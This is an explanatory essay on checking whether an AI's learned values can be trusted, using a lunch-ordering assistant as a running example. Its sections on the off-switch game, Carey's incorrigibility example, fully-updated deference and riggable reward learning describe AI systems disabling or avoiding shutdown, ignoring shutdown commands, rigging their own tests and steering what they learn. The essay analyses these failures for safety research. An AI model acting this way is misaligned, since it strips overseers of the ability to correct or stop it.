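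| Learning does not change or steer her preferences | Only with other data | The designer needs a comparison with people or periods without the assistant, and a normative assumption to judge whether a change is harmful |
| Her preferences are worth serving | Not testable | Her orders contain no standard for judging her preferences |

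## What the system does when the alarm sounds

After an alarm, the system can ask a person, abstain, fall back on a default or shut down. Yudkowsky's 2004 stopping rule already included several of these responses. All of them have drawbacks, and none helps unless the system carries it out. A system that pursues its learned values may have reasons not to do so.

### What each response costs Ana

Suppose the assistant finds out at ten to twelve that Ana tends to tap the dish at the top of the list. It can ask her what she wants, which takes a few seconds. But if she is busy today, she will probably tap the first answer too. She would answer better in a quiet hour, but that would be too late for today's lunch.

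If the assistant abstains, Ana orders for herself and gets soup 76% of the time, as before. If it uses a default, such as the dish most of her colleagues order, she doesn't have to answer a question, but somebody has to choose the default, and the dish may contain something she can't eat. If it shuts down, Ana has to order every lunch herself until someone repairs it.

The right response also depends on how often the check raises false alarms. The ten-day menu test raises one for about 8% of people who don't have the habit. If an assistant ran the test 25 times a year, such a user would have a more than 85% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm led to a question, the user would answer about two unnecessary questions a year. If the first alarm led to a permanent shutdown, most users without the habit would lose their assistant within the year. A designer can therefore use a sensitive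 check with a mild response, but a drastic response requires stronger evidence.

### Stopping halfway

A shutdown leaves the world in whatever state the system had reached. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to move the weekly lunch for 40 colleagues to a new café. The assistant plans to cancel the old order, book the new café and send it a list of allergies. If an alarm stops the assistant after the cancellation, 40 people have no lunch. If an alarm stops it after the booking, the café cooks without knowing about the allergies, which is worse than if the assistant had never started.

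The designer can limit this harm by running the check before the first step that is hard to reverse, and by putting the steps in an order that does little damage if interrupted. Here, the assistant could send the allergy list with the booking and cancel the old order last. The worst result of a stop would then be 40 spare lunches. Some tasks have no safe order. A car on a motorway needs a routine for ending the journey, and that routine should depend as little as possible on the values that set off the alarm, since the car can pull over safely without a detailed theory of what the passenger wants.

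### A guarantee for asking

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when a system can avoid irreparable harm by asking for help. Suppose an assistant orders food for Ana, who has a severe peanut allergy. In each round, the assistant sees a dish and either orders it, rejects it or asks Ana, who acts as its mentor. If it asks, it learns what she would do and does the same.

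The payoff in a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, so the chance of getting through all of them is the product of the payoffs. Small risks add up quickly. A 1% risk each day leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 100 days. The assistant's regret over $T$ rounds is the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

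Here $x_t$ is the situation in round $t$, $y_t$ is what the assistant does, $m(x_t)$ is what the mentor would do, and $\mu_t$ is the payoff. The aim is for total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the assistant asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds.

Being able to ask isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a system that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides situations into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the system choose in another. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the system has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. In their construction, a wrong guess can carry a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, yet the system's chance of getting through all million rounds without a catastrophe is less than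 1 in 70,000.

The guarantee therefore needs two assumptions that let the system learn from its questions. The first is that the mentor follows a fixed rule from a class that the system knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. The second, called local generalisation, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))\right| \le L \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

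The right-hand side is the distance between the situations $x$ and $x'$, multiplied by a constant $L$.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each rule that Ana, the mentor, might be following. It asks her at random moments and lowers the weight of rules that predicted a different answer. In other rounds, it draws a rule according to the weights. It then looks through the recorded dishes for which Ana chose the action that rule recommends, and finds the one most similar to the current dish. If the two are too different, it asks her. Otherwise it follows the rule.

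The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the comparison with past dishes limits the harm from each one. If the assistant orders a dish that Ana would have refused, she must have accepted a similar one, so local generalisation limits the extra risk. The assistant never has to see the payoffs. This is realistic, because nobody can observe the probability of an accident that didn't happen.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With $n$ features, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of rounds with a question shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table gives these factors for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

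| Features | Factor for regret | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten features, halving the share of questions would take more than four trillion times as many rounds.

### What the assistant has to take on trust

Local generalisation can fail if the assistant's measure of similarity ignores something important. Two curries may match on price, calories and spiciness when only one contains peanuts. If Ana approved the safe curry, the assistant would order the dangerous one without asking. Plaut and colleagues note that the algorithm needs only a measure of distance and doesn't have to know what the features mean. But the distance must still reflect whatever makes a dish dangerous, so the guarantee depends on the precondition about missing features.

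The guarantee also compares the assistant only with its mentor. If Ana taps the top dish without reading the ingredients, an assistant that learns from those answers can be as reckless as she is and still have no regret. Plaut and colleagues think that risky applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Their model also assumes that the mentor answers immediately, however often the assistant asks.

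*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a system that must also earn a high reward when its actions can have permanent effects. The system's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives an earlier guarantee that doesn't assume similar situations are similarly safe. The agent ranks its theories of the world by probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover a chosen share $q$ of its belief, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case under those theories. It asks its mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

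Suppose no one at Ana's office has ever had an allergic reaction. One theory is that everything works as it really does until somebody has a reaction, after which all rewards are zero forever. Nothing has contradicted this theory yet, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent still takes it into account and avoids any plan that would cause a reaction. In general, the probability that the agent itself ever causes a given event for the first time is at most

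$$\frac{1-q}{c\,w}$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true theory and $c$ is how probable the pessimistic version is relative to it. If both are one in a thousand, limiting the risk to 1% takes a $q$ of 99.999999%. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, but the theorem covers welcome firsts as well as disasters, so the same caution can prevent a cure as well as a poisoning. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true theory is among those the agent considers, and they acknowledge that the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of theories.

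### Would the system let anyone stop it?

These guarantees assume that the system asks whenever the algorithm requires it to. A system that does whatever scores best by its learned values will accept being stopped only if accepting scores best. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when that happens. In the game, a robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

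Suppose the assistant is considering a year-long catering contract for the office. It assigns probability 0.6 to the contract being worth +10 and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. Signing at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If Ana knows the contract's true value, she will approve a good one and stop a bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average and is the best of the three options.

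Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and that it gains if it thinks its action might be either good or bad. But as the robot grows more confident, it gains less from deferring, and the person must make fewer errors for deferring to be worthwhile. The last column of the table gives the error rate below which deferring is the best option.

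| Robot's probability that the contract is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring if Ana never errs | Ana's error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Deferring never gains |

Sometimes a robot should ignore the person. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the toddler an off switch. A designer also can't make the robot as uncertain as possible just to keep it obedient, because a robot that underrates its own knowledge is less useful.

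*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that the result depends on playing the game once, with a rational person who loses nothing by giving feedback. CIRL, also known as an assistance game, is a general framework where a robot pursues a person's values without knowing them, and corrigibility means accepting correction. At 90% confidence the assistant gains 2 by deferring, so if an interruption would set Ana back by more than 2, it signs without asking. If cancelling the contract halfway through would mean a loss of 20 or more, Ana gains nothing from the switch, even when she knows that the contract is bad.

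In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the robot and the person each see only part of the situation, which can give the robot new reasons to disable the switch. If the robot can observe everything the person observes, it has no incentive to defer.

### A robot that is certain and wrong

Now suppose the assistant is wrongly certain that the contract is worth +10, when the real odds are still 60 to 40. It calculates that deferring to Ana gains nothing even if she never errs, and loses something if she errs at all, so it has a reason to sign without waiting. On average, signing loses the office 2, whereas deferring would have gained 6.

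*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can produce this kind of certainty. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky option is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky option and ignores any instruction to shut down. In half of those cases, the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in any other case.

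A hard-coded rule to shut down on command makes the average result positive again, but only if the robot can't avoid situations where it would receive the command. Carey tried two ways of removing the robot's motive to avoid them. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes a working robot shut itself down too and achieve nothing. The second, called utility indifference, gives the robot the same reward for shutting down that it would have earned by continuing. This works if the robot has to give something up to avoid the shutdown switch. But the robot will avoid the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts.

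A built-in check can share the error it is supposed to find. Milli and colleagues' test for missing features has a robot obey orders for an initial period and checks whether its model can account for them. Carey imagines a robot that mistakes two different actions for one. In Ana's case, the software might record plain noodles and noodles with peanuts as the same dish. She always orders the plain ones, and the assistant correctly predicts "noodles" every day. It passes the test, takes over the ordering and sends her noodles with peanuts. If the software confused "shut down" with "carry on", the assistant would pass the test and then ignore every command to shut down.

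Carey therefore recommends putting the shutdown command in a small, simple module that programmers can verify separately, and giving the system a slight reason to keep that module. The module has to work even if the rest of the system is wrong about values, probabilities or the available actions. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi separates the system's goals and ranks deference to people and preservation of the switch above the task. He claims this is the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game, including versions with several steps and hidden information, but someone still has to specify deference correctly.

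### What happens after the robot has learned everything it can

Even a robot that starts out uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out this objection and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose centre at Berkeley (CHAI) works on assistance games. In the objection's version of the game, the robot can also refuse to be switched off, keep gathering information about what people want and then act on it.

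In the catering example, suppose the assistant could learn the contract's true value by watching Ana for a week, at a loss of 0.5. The assistant estimates that watching and then deciding for itself is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. If Ana errs 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth only 4.6, so the assistant would disable the switch and watch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that other sources of information might have this effect.

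An assistant that ends up with the right values does no harm, but one whose possible theories of what people want are all wrong is dangerous. In the article's example, an AI believes that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It can ask which colour they like, but it will never conclude that they don't want the universe full of office supplies. Once it has learned the colour, it treats anything else they say as irrelevant.

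Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such terrible values only if its designers gave every other theory zero probability, which they should never do. If the true values were missing but the AI found some that were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also argued that "keep watching" is an action, so unless the AI is sure that watching is harmless, it should announce the plan and let people object. He sees no problem if watching really is harmless.

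Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to learn enough to make exploring worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from human values. According to the article, the central question is whether an AI could arrive at a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

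Russell's condition on the starting probabilities seems necessary but not sufficient. Because of the planner problem, an assistant that considers Ana's true values possible may still be unable to single them out, however well it predicts her. It would remain uncertain about her values, but that would give it no reason to defer, because it could already predict when she would reach for the switch and would learn nothing from her decision. This supports Yudkowsky's view that uncertainty about values can't replace a working off switch, although it doesn't show that the remaining error must be large.

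### Learning that the agent can steer

A system may also accept correction but influence what the correction will be. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer settles the question. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well in. Whether the child is learning which career to pursue or choosing it depends on what the parents would say.

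| What the child expects | Type of learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer, but not the average |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

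A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible world. The history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program should try to make White or Black win, and the program always plays the side the coin picks. If the program secretly reverses the goal, each goal still has a 50% chance, but the program now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier.

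Riggable processes can make an agent do things that are bad by every standard it might learn. If asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's reward in either career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is better than the 1 point available to a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of the rewards.

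They also trained agents on a small grid with the two parents, money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. One agent already knew that the mother would say banker, but its rules counted the answer only if it had asked, so it walked over to ask her anyway and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. Another knew that both parents would say doctor. As long as it didn't ask, it could count half the banker's reward, so it avoided both parents and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own count, but by the standard the parents would have given, it scored −0.1 instead of the 0.9 it could have scored.

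An alarm can create the same incentive. Suppose the assistant is allowed to keep ordering until Ana says its model of her is wrong. If it values its own orders highly and can predict that she would object, it does best by not asking.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what would have happened without the agent. In their example, an agent told to pursue whatever goal an envelope will contain in an hour can write its own goal and put it inside. Writing a note achieves nothing if the agent must instead pursue the goal the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. Ana's assistant could likewise try to learn what she would have ordered if nobody had installed it. But nobody can observe that directly, and on her busy days she would still have ordered soup.

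This remedy conflicts with asking for help because, as Armstrong and colleagues say, a process that people can correct while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers would have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as asking for help.

### Holding part of the goal back

The essay *Detect Goodhart and shut down* tries to design an agent that has an incentive to find out whether its goal is wrong. Goodharting here means exploiting a difference between the goal someone wrote down and the one they meant. In a commenter's example, a language model playing Minecraft was told to collect wood and took it from somebody's house.

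The essay adapts the usual method of testing a model on held-back data. A goal such as "hot coffee on the desk in five minutes" has no spare data to hold back, so the designer has to describe the same outcome in many overlapping ways. Some descriptions become the goal $g$, and the rest become a validation goal $q$. For the coffee, $q$ might require that the house stays quiet, that the building uses a normal amount of energy and that nobody nearby spends an unusual amount of money. A plan that satisfies $q$ without being optimised for it is probably not exploiting a loophole.

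The agent's actual goal is fact-conditional: if $g$ is correctly specified, pursue $g$, otherwise shut down. The scheme then works as follows.

1. The agent makes a plan for this combined goal. It doesn't yet know whether $g$ is correctly specified, so the plan begins with a test.
2. For the test, the agent works out what a planner would do if it cared only about $g$.
3. It predicts whether that plan would also satisfy $q$.
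4. If so, the agent goes on to pursue $g$. If not, it shuts down.

The scheme works only if the planner in step 2 believes that its plan will go into effect immediately. If it knows about the test, it will treat $q$ as an obstacle and design a plan that passes. The essay suggests that this belief is feasible because agents often simulate others, as a game-playing program does when it predicts an opponent's moves. The belief seems less secure in a planner with wide knowledge of the world, which might work out that someone could be testing it. Designers can also ruin the test by rewriting $g$ until it passes, because this fits the goal to the validation set.

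The agent might also rig the test. As an "escape valve", the essay proposes giving shutdown a higher value than success, so that an agent able to rig the test would make itself fail. This is safer than rigging a pass, but the agent would then do nothing useful, as in Carey's game with a large reward for shutting down.

### Does the agent want an honest test?

One commenter doubted that the agent could leave the test alone, because an agent with accurate beliefs would know that it can affect the result. The author replied that the agent would know this but wouldn't want to interfere, just as people don't tamper with a medical test when they need the result to choose a treatment.

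The commenter answered that the agent must prefer some plans to others, or it would be useless. Suppose it prefers plan A+ to plan A. If it can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it can't regard shutdown as exactly as good as both. Either it prefers A+ to shutdown and has a reason to help A+ pass, or it prefers shutdown to A and has a reason to make A fail. The commenter proposed giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it would have no preference between outcomes that differ in whether its plan passes. Similarly, a person may have no preference between a job in Leeds and one in Rome, and still have none if the Leeds job pays £100 more.

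The author finds that approach unnatural and argues that the conditional goal already makes honest information valuable. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent values achieving $g$ at 10 if $g$ is correctly specified and 0 if it isn't, and values shutting down at 1 if it isn't. It thinks there is a 60% chance that $g$ is correct. With an accurate test, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. If it rigs the test to pass every time, it expects only 6, so it prefers the honest test. But if "correctly specified" just means that the test came out positive, a rigged pass is worth 10. The medical analogy therefore holds only if correctness is a fact the agent can't influence, as in Armstrong and colleagues' uninfluenceable processes. The author wants the agent to treat correctness like a fact about the past, but admits that specifying such a belief in an advanced AI could be very difficult.

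Another commenter argued that the scheme would block good ideas along with bad ones, because people call a surprising plan clever when they like the result and Goodharting when they don't. The author replied that the plans themselves differ, because a Goodharting plan exploits a gap between the stated goal and the intended one. If $q$ contains only things people actually want, a clever plan should pass.

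The commenter accepted this for requirements that repeat what people want, but not for ones that only describe the solution they expect. The essay's list for the coffee includes using the kettle in the kitchen, which would rule out buying a cup from the café next door, even if Ana would be just as happy with it. The author conceded that there may have been too many such requirements, but defended some of them. For example, people both expect and want coffee-making to be quiet.

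The commenter also thought that a shutdown should have consequences for the people responsible, who might have to discard the goal and start again. If they restart the agent with the same goal, it will make the same plan.

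## Whether values that pass every check are good values

Even if Ana's assistant passes every check, letting it act on what it has learned may be a mistake, because the argument for doing so depends on three premises.

1. The preconditions hold.
2. If the preconditions hold, the procedure returns what people value.
3. What people value is good to act on.

The checks described so far support only the premise that the preconditions hold. They also leave out the last of Ana's seven preconditions, that her preferences are worth serving, which is the third premise applied to one person. If each of the three premises is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 73% chance of holding. Perfect checks would make only one premise certain, which would raise that chance to 81%.

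### Does Ana have values for the assistant to find?

The second premise assumes that people have values independently of the procedure used to find them. On one view, they don't, because a person is a cluster of atoms, and nobody can find preferences in her without first describing her as an agent with goals, beliefs and errors. Many such descriptions fit. Once a designer has chosen one, there are no further "actual preferences" to compare the result with, so the best the designer can do is model people as they would want to be modeled.

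*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* discusses a plan that lends itself to this view. Armstrong would collect simple preferences, each with what the person was picturing at the time, sort them by level and combine them into one utility function. The post argues that values appear only in a narrow range of levels of description, between biology and population statistics. For example, someone who wants to stay healthy and someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would make much the same choices today. If doctors could replace organs with machines, the first might accept and the second would refuse.

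A commenter on the post defends the opposite view. The commenter argues that although brains differ in how they store concepts, people who visit a foreign country and make an honest effort learn what the locals value reasonably well, so there must be something to learn. The commenter adds that a system doesn't have to generalise perfectly, because it can look for every reasonable interpretation of what it has seen and ask people about cases where the interpretations differ. The author replies that people who agree on everyday cases can disagree widely about strange ones, such as visions of utopia, and that their answers about those cases often contradict each other.

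The traveller's success fits both views. It shows that people describe one another in similar enough ways to agree about ordinary life, but it is little evidence about whether they would agree in cases nobody has faced.

The two views give a check different meanings. Suppose three procedures produce three answers about Ana.

| What the procedure counts | Ana's favourite |
|---|---|
| Orders on days when she reads the menu | Noodles |
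| All her orders | Soup |
| What she says after a week of thinking about her health | Salad |

If Ana has actual values, at least two of these answers are wrong. A sound check would then pass only answers close to her values, although her behaviour can't show which answers those are. If she has no values apart from a procedure, all three answers are correct by their own rules, and a check has no independent values to compare them with. It could still test whether an answer stays roughly the same under small changes to the procedure, and whether Ana accepts the procedure once she understands it. When a check raises an alarm, someone who believes in actual values should collect more evidence, while someone who doesn't should ask Ana which procedure she wants used.

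*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* gives an extreme example of a result that depends on the procedure. In it, delegates representing everyone's extrapolated wishes negotiate over the future. One group of fanatics has a holy law that forbids any deal with heretics, and another that commands the group to do everything possible to secure its children's religious upbringing, which here requires a deal. These fanatics end up controlling the AI if the extrapolation favours the second law, but a different group does if it favours the first. A test that varied the extrapolation slightly would at least expose this dependence.

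Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a position between the two views, arguing that people construct preferences from reasons and values by judging options in several respects and then trying to weigh those judgements together. A learner can discover those reasons, but people don't always succeed in weighing the judgements. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom, and have no preference either way. A procedure that gives every option a number will rank the two options anyway. A designer can detect that the weighing has failed because, as with the jobs in Leeds and Rome, a small improvement to one option won't settle the choice.

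### When people learn to want less

The third premise can fail even if the procedure describes people's values perfectly. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have lowered to fit poor options, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Suppose Ana's colleague Ben spent ten years in a warehouse where the only lunch was bread, and taught himself to want nothing else. At the café he orders plain bread every day, wherever it appears on the menu. His choices are stable and consistent, so he passes every check that Ana failed, and the assistant will order him bread for as long as he works there. If the assistant divided a lunch budget by how much each person seemed to want, Ben would get the smallest share because his years of deprivation taught him to want so little.

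The assistant could serve Ben noodles for a month and see whether he comes to like them. If he does, the month may have revealed a taste he always had or given him a new one. When Ana got used to soup because the assistant kept ordering it, that counted as a failure. Most people would call Ben's change an improvement because they think ten years of bread was a deprivation, but the assistant can't learn that judgement from his orders.

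Manipulation by someone other than the assistant causes a similar problem. If advertisers spent years persuading Ana that noodles are unhealthy, comparing her orders before and after she installed the assistant won't reveal their influence, because her tastes had already changed. The assistant could tell her how she came to hold the belief and see whether she keeps it. That might undo a shallow influence, but a thoroughly manipulated person may hear the whole story and still approve.

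### Values that evolution may have distorted

Some philosophers think everyone's values have a suspect history. Dale and Saad explain the argument with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

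According to evolutionary debunking arguments, if natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, those values are unjustified, though not necessarily wrong. Some versions are local and apply only to particular values, such as the wish for retribution or the tendency to favour our own species, while global versions apply to all of morality.

The most ambitious version of the argument is that human values are deeply mistaken and nobody can correct them. Telling an AI to follow the true morality, whatever that is, wouldn't solve the problem, because the decision to do so also rests on human values. Testing behaviour wouldn't help either. The shuffled menu works because position shouldn't affect Ana's choices, but nobody can compare people with a group whose values natural selection didn't shape.

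These arguments are very controversial. Critics object, for instance, that the same reasoning would undermine many beliefs outside morality. Dale and Saad don't claim the arguments succeed, but argue that even doubtful arguments can matter by lowering our confidence in some values. They also argue that the damage from following mistaken values depends on how mistaken they are. An AI that follows human morality may still do tolerably well if that morality is only roughly right. It could cause a catastrophe if that morality is badly wrong, though perhaps no worse than the ones people cause by acting on those values themselves.

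Dale and Saad show that evidence about how a moral belief evolved can count against it even if morality depends on human attitudes. That dependence may seem to protect moral beliefs more than it does, because etiquette also depends on attitudes, and nobody could debunk its rules by explaining where they came from. Suppose that what is right is whatever people would settle on after reflecting with full information, and that someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If fully informed people would drop that belief because of how it evolved, then evidence about its evolution counts against it.

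Local arguments seem more useful to a designer, because they leave other values in place that can be used to correct the mistaken ones. If people's indifference to chickens came from a general habit of favouring their own group, their concern about suffering could still be a reason to reject that indifference. Dale and Saad would still prefer that an AI change its values too little rather than too much in response to such arguments. An AI that ignores a good argument may leave a mistake for people to correct later, but accepting a bad one could turn a safe AI into a dangerous one.

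### Role standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target for a different reason. They group four ideas under the name "preferentist": that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI serves one person well by satisfying her preferences, and that it serves many people well by satisfying their combined preferences. They say utility theory leaves open questions such as how to value animal lives and when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency.

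Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose role standards, which the people affected by an AI system would negotiate. They criticise current training methods for confusing judgements about a particular standard with people's overall preferences. Using role standards would change the questions that developers ask raters. If developers ask Ana which of two answers she prefers, she may pick the one that tells her that soup is healthier than it is, but if they ask which answer a good assistant would give, she may pick the honest one.

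Role standards might help Ben. The office could agree that a lunch assistant should offer everyone variety, whatever they have learned to expect. But the histories of the people who negotiate the standards shape their values too. If most of the office had come from the same warehouse, they might agree on bread, so debunking arguments apply to the negotiators' values as much as to Ana's.

### How a preferentist can answer

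Defenders of preferences can aim for what people would want if they were better informed and thought more carefully. Ben might want more than bread once he understood why he had stopped wanting it. Dale and Saad note that an AI with this kind of target would have to take debunking arguments into account if informed people would do so. The target can therefore accommodate many of the objections, but it is further from anything a designer can observe.

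Someone also has to decide what counts as thinking better. Yudkowsky points out that it would be circular for a system to begin by asking how people would define wisdom if they were wiser, because it would already need a definition of "wiser". It can instead ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then continue from that definition. The result still depends on where the designer starts.

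Yudkowsky has a second answer, for people who fear that human wishes are too nasty to extrapolate. He argues that anyone who recoils from an imagined outcome is judging it by a human standard, which extrapolation is meant to draw on. A designer who wants to extrapolate compassion but leave out hatred is also making a human judgement. When a questioner worried that a majority could override basic rights, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn of such rights only from the people who believe in them. He added that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

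This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to find a standard outside human judgement, but it doesn't show that the procedure will give the best human standards enough weight. The people who see what is wrong with an institution may be a small minority, as opponents of slavery have been at times, and a procedure that looks for broad agreement could overlook their views.

The premise that people's values are good to act on is easier to defend for a particular system with limited effects than as a general rule. Dale and Saad allow that there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user, but they don't accept the same for a system that could shape the future of humanity. Ana may love fried noodles partly because her ancestors were short of calories, but that is hardly a reason for her assistant to refuse her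 a plate of them.

### When two questions can certify an assistant

If a designer can't be sure that the learned values are good, someone else could examine them before the system acts. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) studied how few questions such an examiner needs. They compared their method to a driving test because the same short test should work for any robot, however it learned its values.

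They call a robot's behaviour $\pi'$ aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, in every situation $s$,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon$$

Here $R$ is the human examiner's reward function, $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest value achievable under $R$ starting from $s$, and $V^{\pi'}_R(s)$ is the value the robot achieves from $s$. Alignment is exact when $\epsilon$ is 0.

Suppose Ana scores each dish as $a$ times its flavour plus $b$ times its lightness, with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$. An assistant uses the same formula, but its weights may differ. The last column of the table shows which weights would make the assistant rank noodles above each of the other dishes.

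| Dish | Flavour | Lightness | Ana's score | Noodles rank higher if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | 2 | 2 | 10 | – |
| Soup | 1 | 3 | 9 | $a > b$ |
| Curry | 3 | 0 | 9 | $2b > a$ |
| Salad | 0 | 3 | 6 | $2a > b$ |
| Burger | 2 | 0 | 6 | $b > 0$ |
| Sandwich | 1 | 1 | 5 | $a + b > 0$ |

The examiner only needs to ask whether the assistant prefers noodles to soup and noodles to curry. If it prefers noodles in both cases, $a$ lies between $b$ and $2b$, so both weights are positive and the other three conditions follow. The assistant will then choose noodles from this menu whatever its exact weights are, so checking values can take fewer questions than learning them.

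Brown and colleagues prove that a test of this kind can establish exact alignment for decisions that involve many steps. The examiner lists every comparison between a best action and a worse one, and drops those that follow from the rest. In one of their examples, a robot crossing an island gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step on ordinary ground and loses 50 for each step in water. The examiner needs to ask only whether the robot would rather reach the goal than walk over more ordinary ground, and whether it would rather cross ordinary ground than water.

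The proof assumes that the robot always picks what it values most and scores outcomes by a weighted sum of features that the examiner also uses. Suppose the assistant has Ana's weights but also adds 5 points to whatever is listed first. If the examiner lists noodles first in both questions, the assistant passes. At the café, where soup is listed first, it gives soup 14 points and noodles 10. Brown and colleagues suggest that a robot could detect missing features with Bobu and colleagues' method, which estimates how well any known goal explains a person's behaviour. The examiner's certificate would then also depend on that method.

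An examiner who can only watch what a robot does can't establish that it is exactly aligned, since a robot that acts partly at random might act differently next time. Brown and colleagues designed short tests for this case. The best of them were nearly perfect in simple grid worlds but had no guarantee.

Most people can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's preferences. In a driving simulation, they first used an artificial examiner whose reward function they knew. The best tests judged every case correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 questions the examiner had answered. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time.

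They also prove that two test environments can be enough to certify a robot for any number of others that share the same situations and reward function. But the examiner must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in each one.

A test like this could catch the error about soup. If Ana answers the questions in a quiet hour, she will say she prefers noodles to soup, and the assistant will fail. But if the designer builds the test from her 100 past orders, the assistant will pass with soup as her favourite. The test measures agreement with the examiner, so it is only as good as the examiner's values.

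### An off switch without a steering wheel

The 2004 essay on extrapolated volition describes a final check before programmers start an AI that they can't stop. They could appoint a Last Judge, someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The AI would start only after a yes.

Yudkowsky limits the judge to one bit of information so that nobody can use the role to design the future. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before, whereas a judge who could edit the outcome would rule everyone. Even the three attempts he would allow the programmers give them some control, about 1.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

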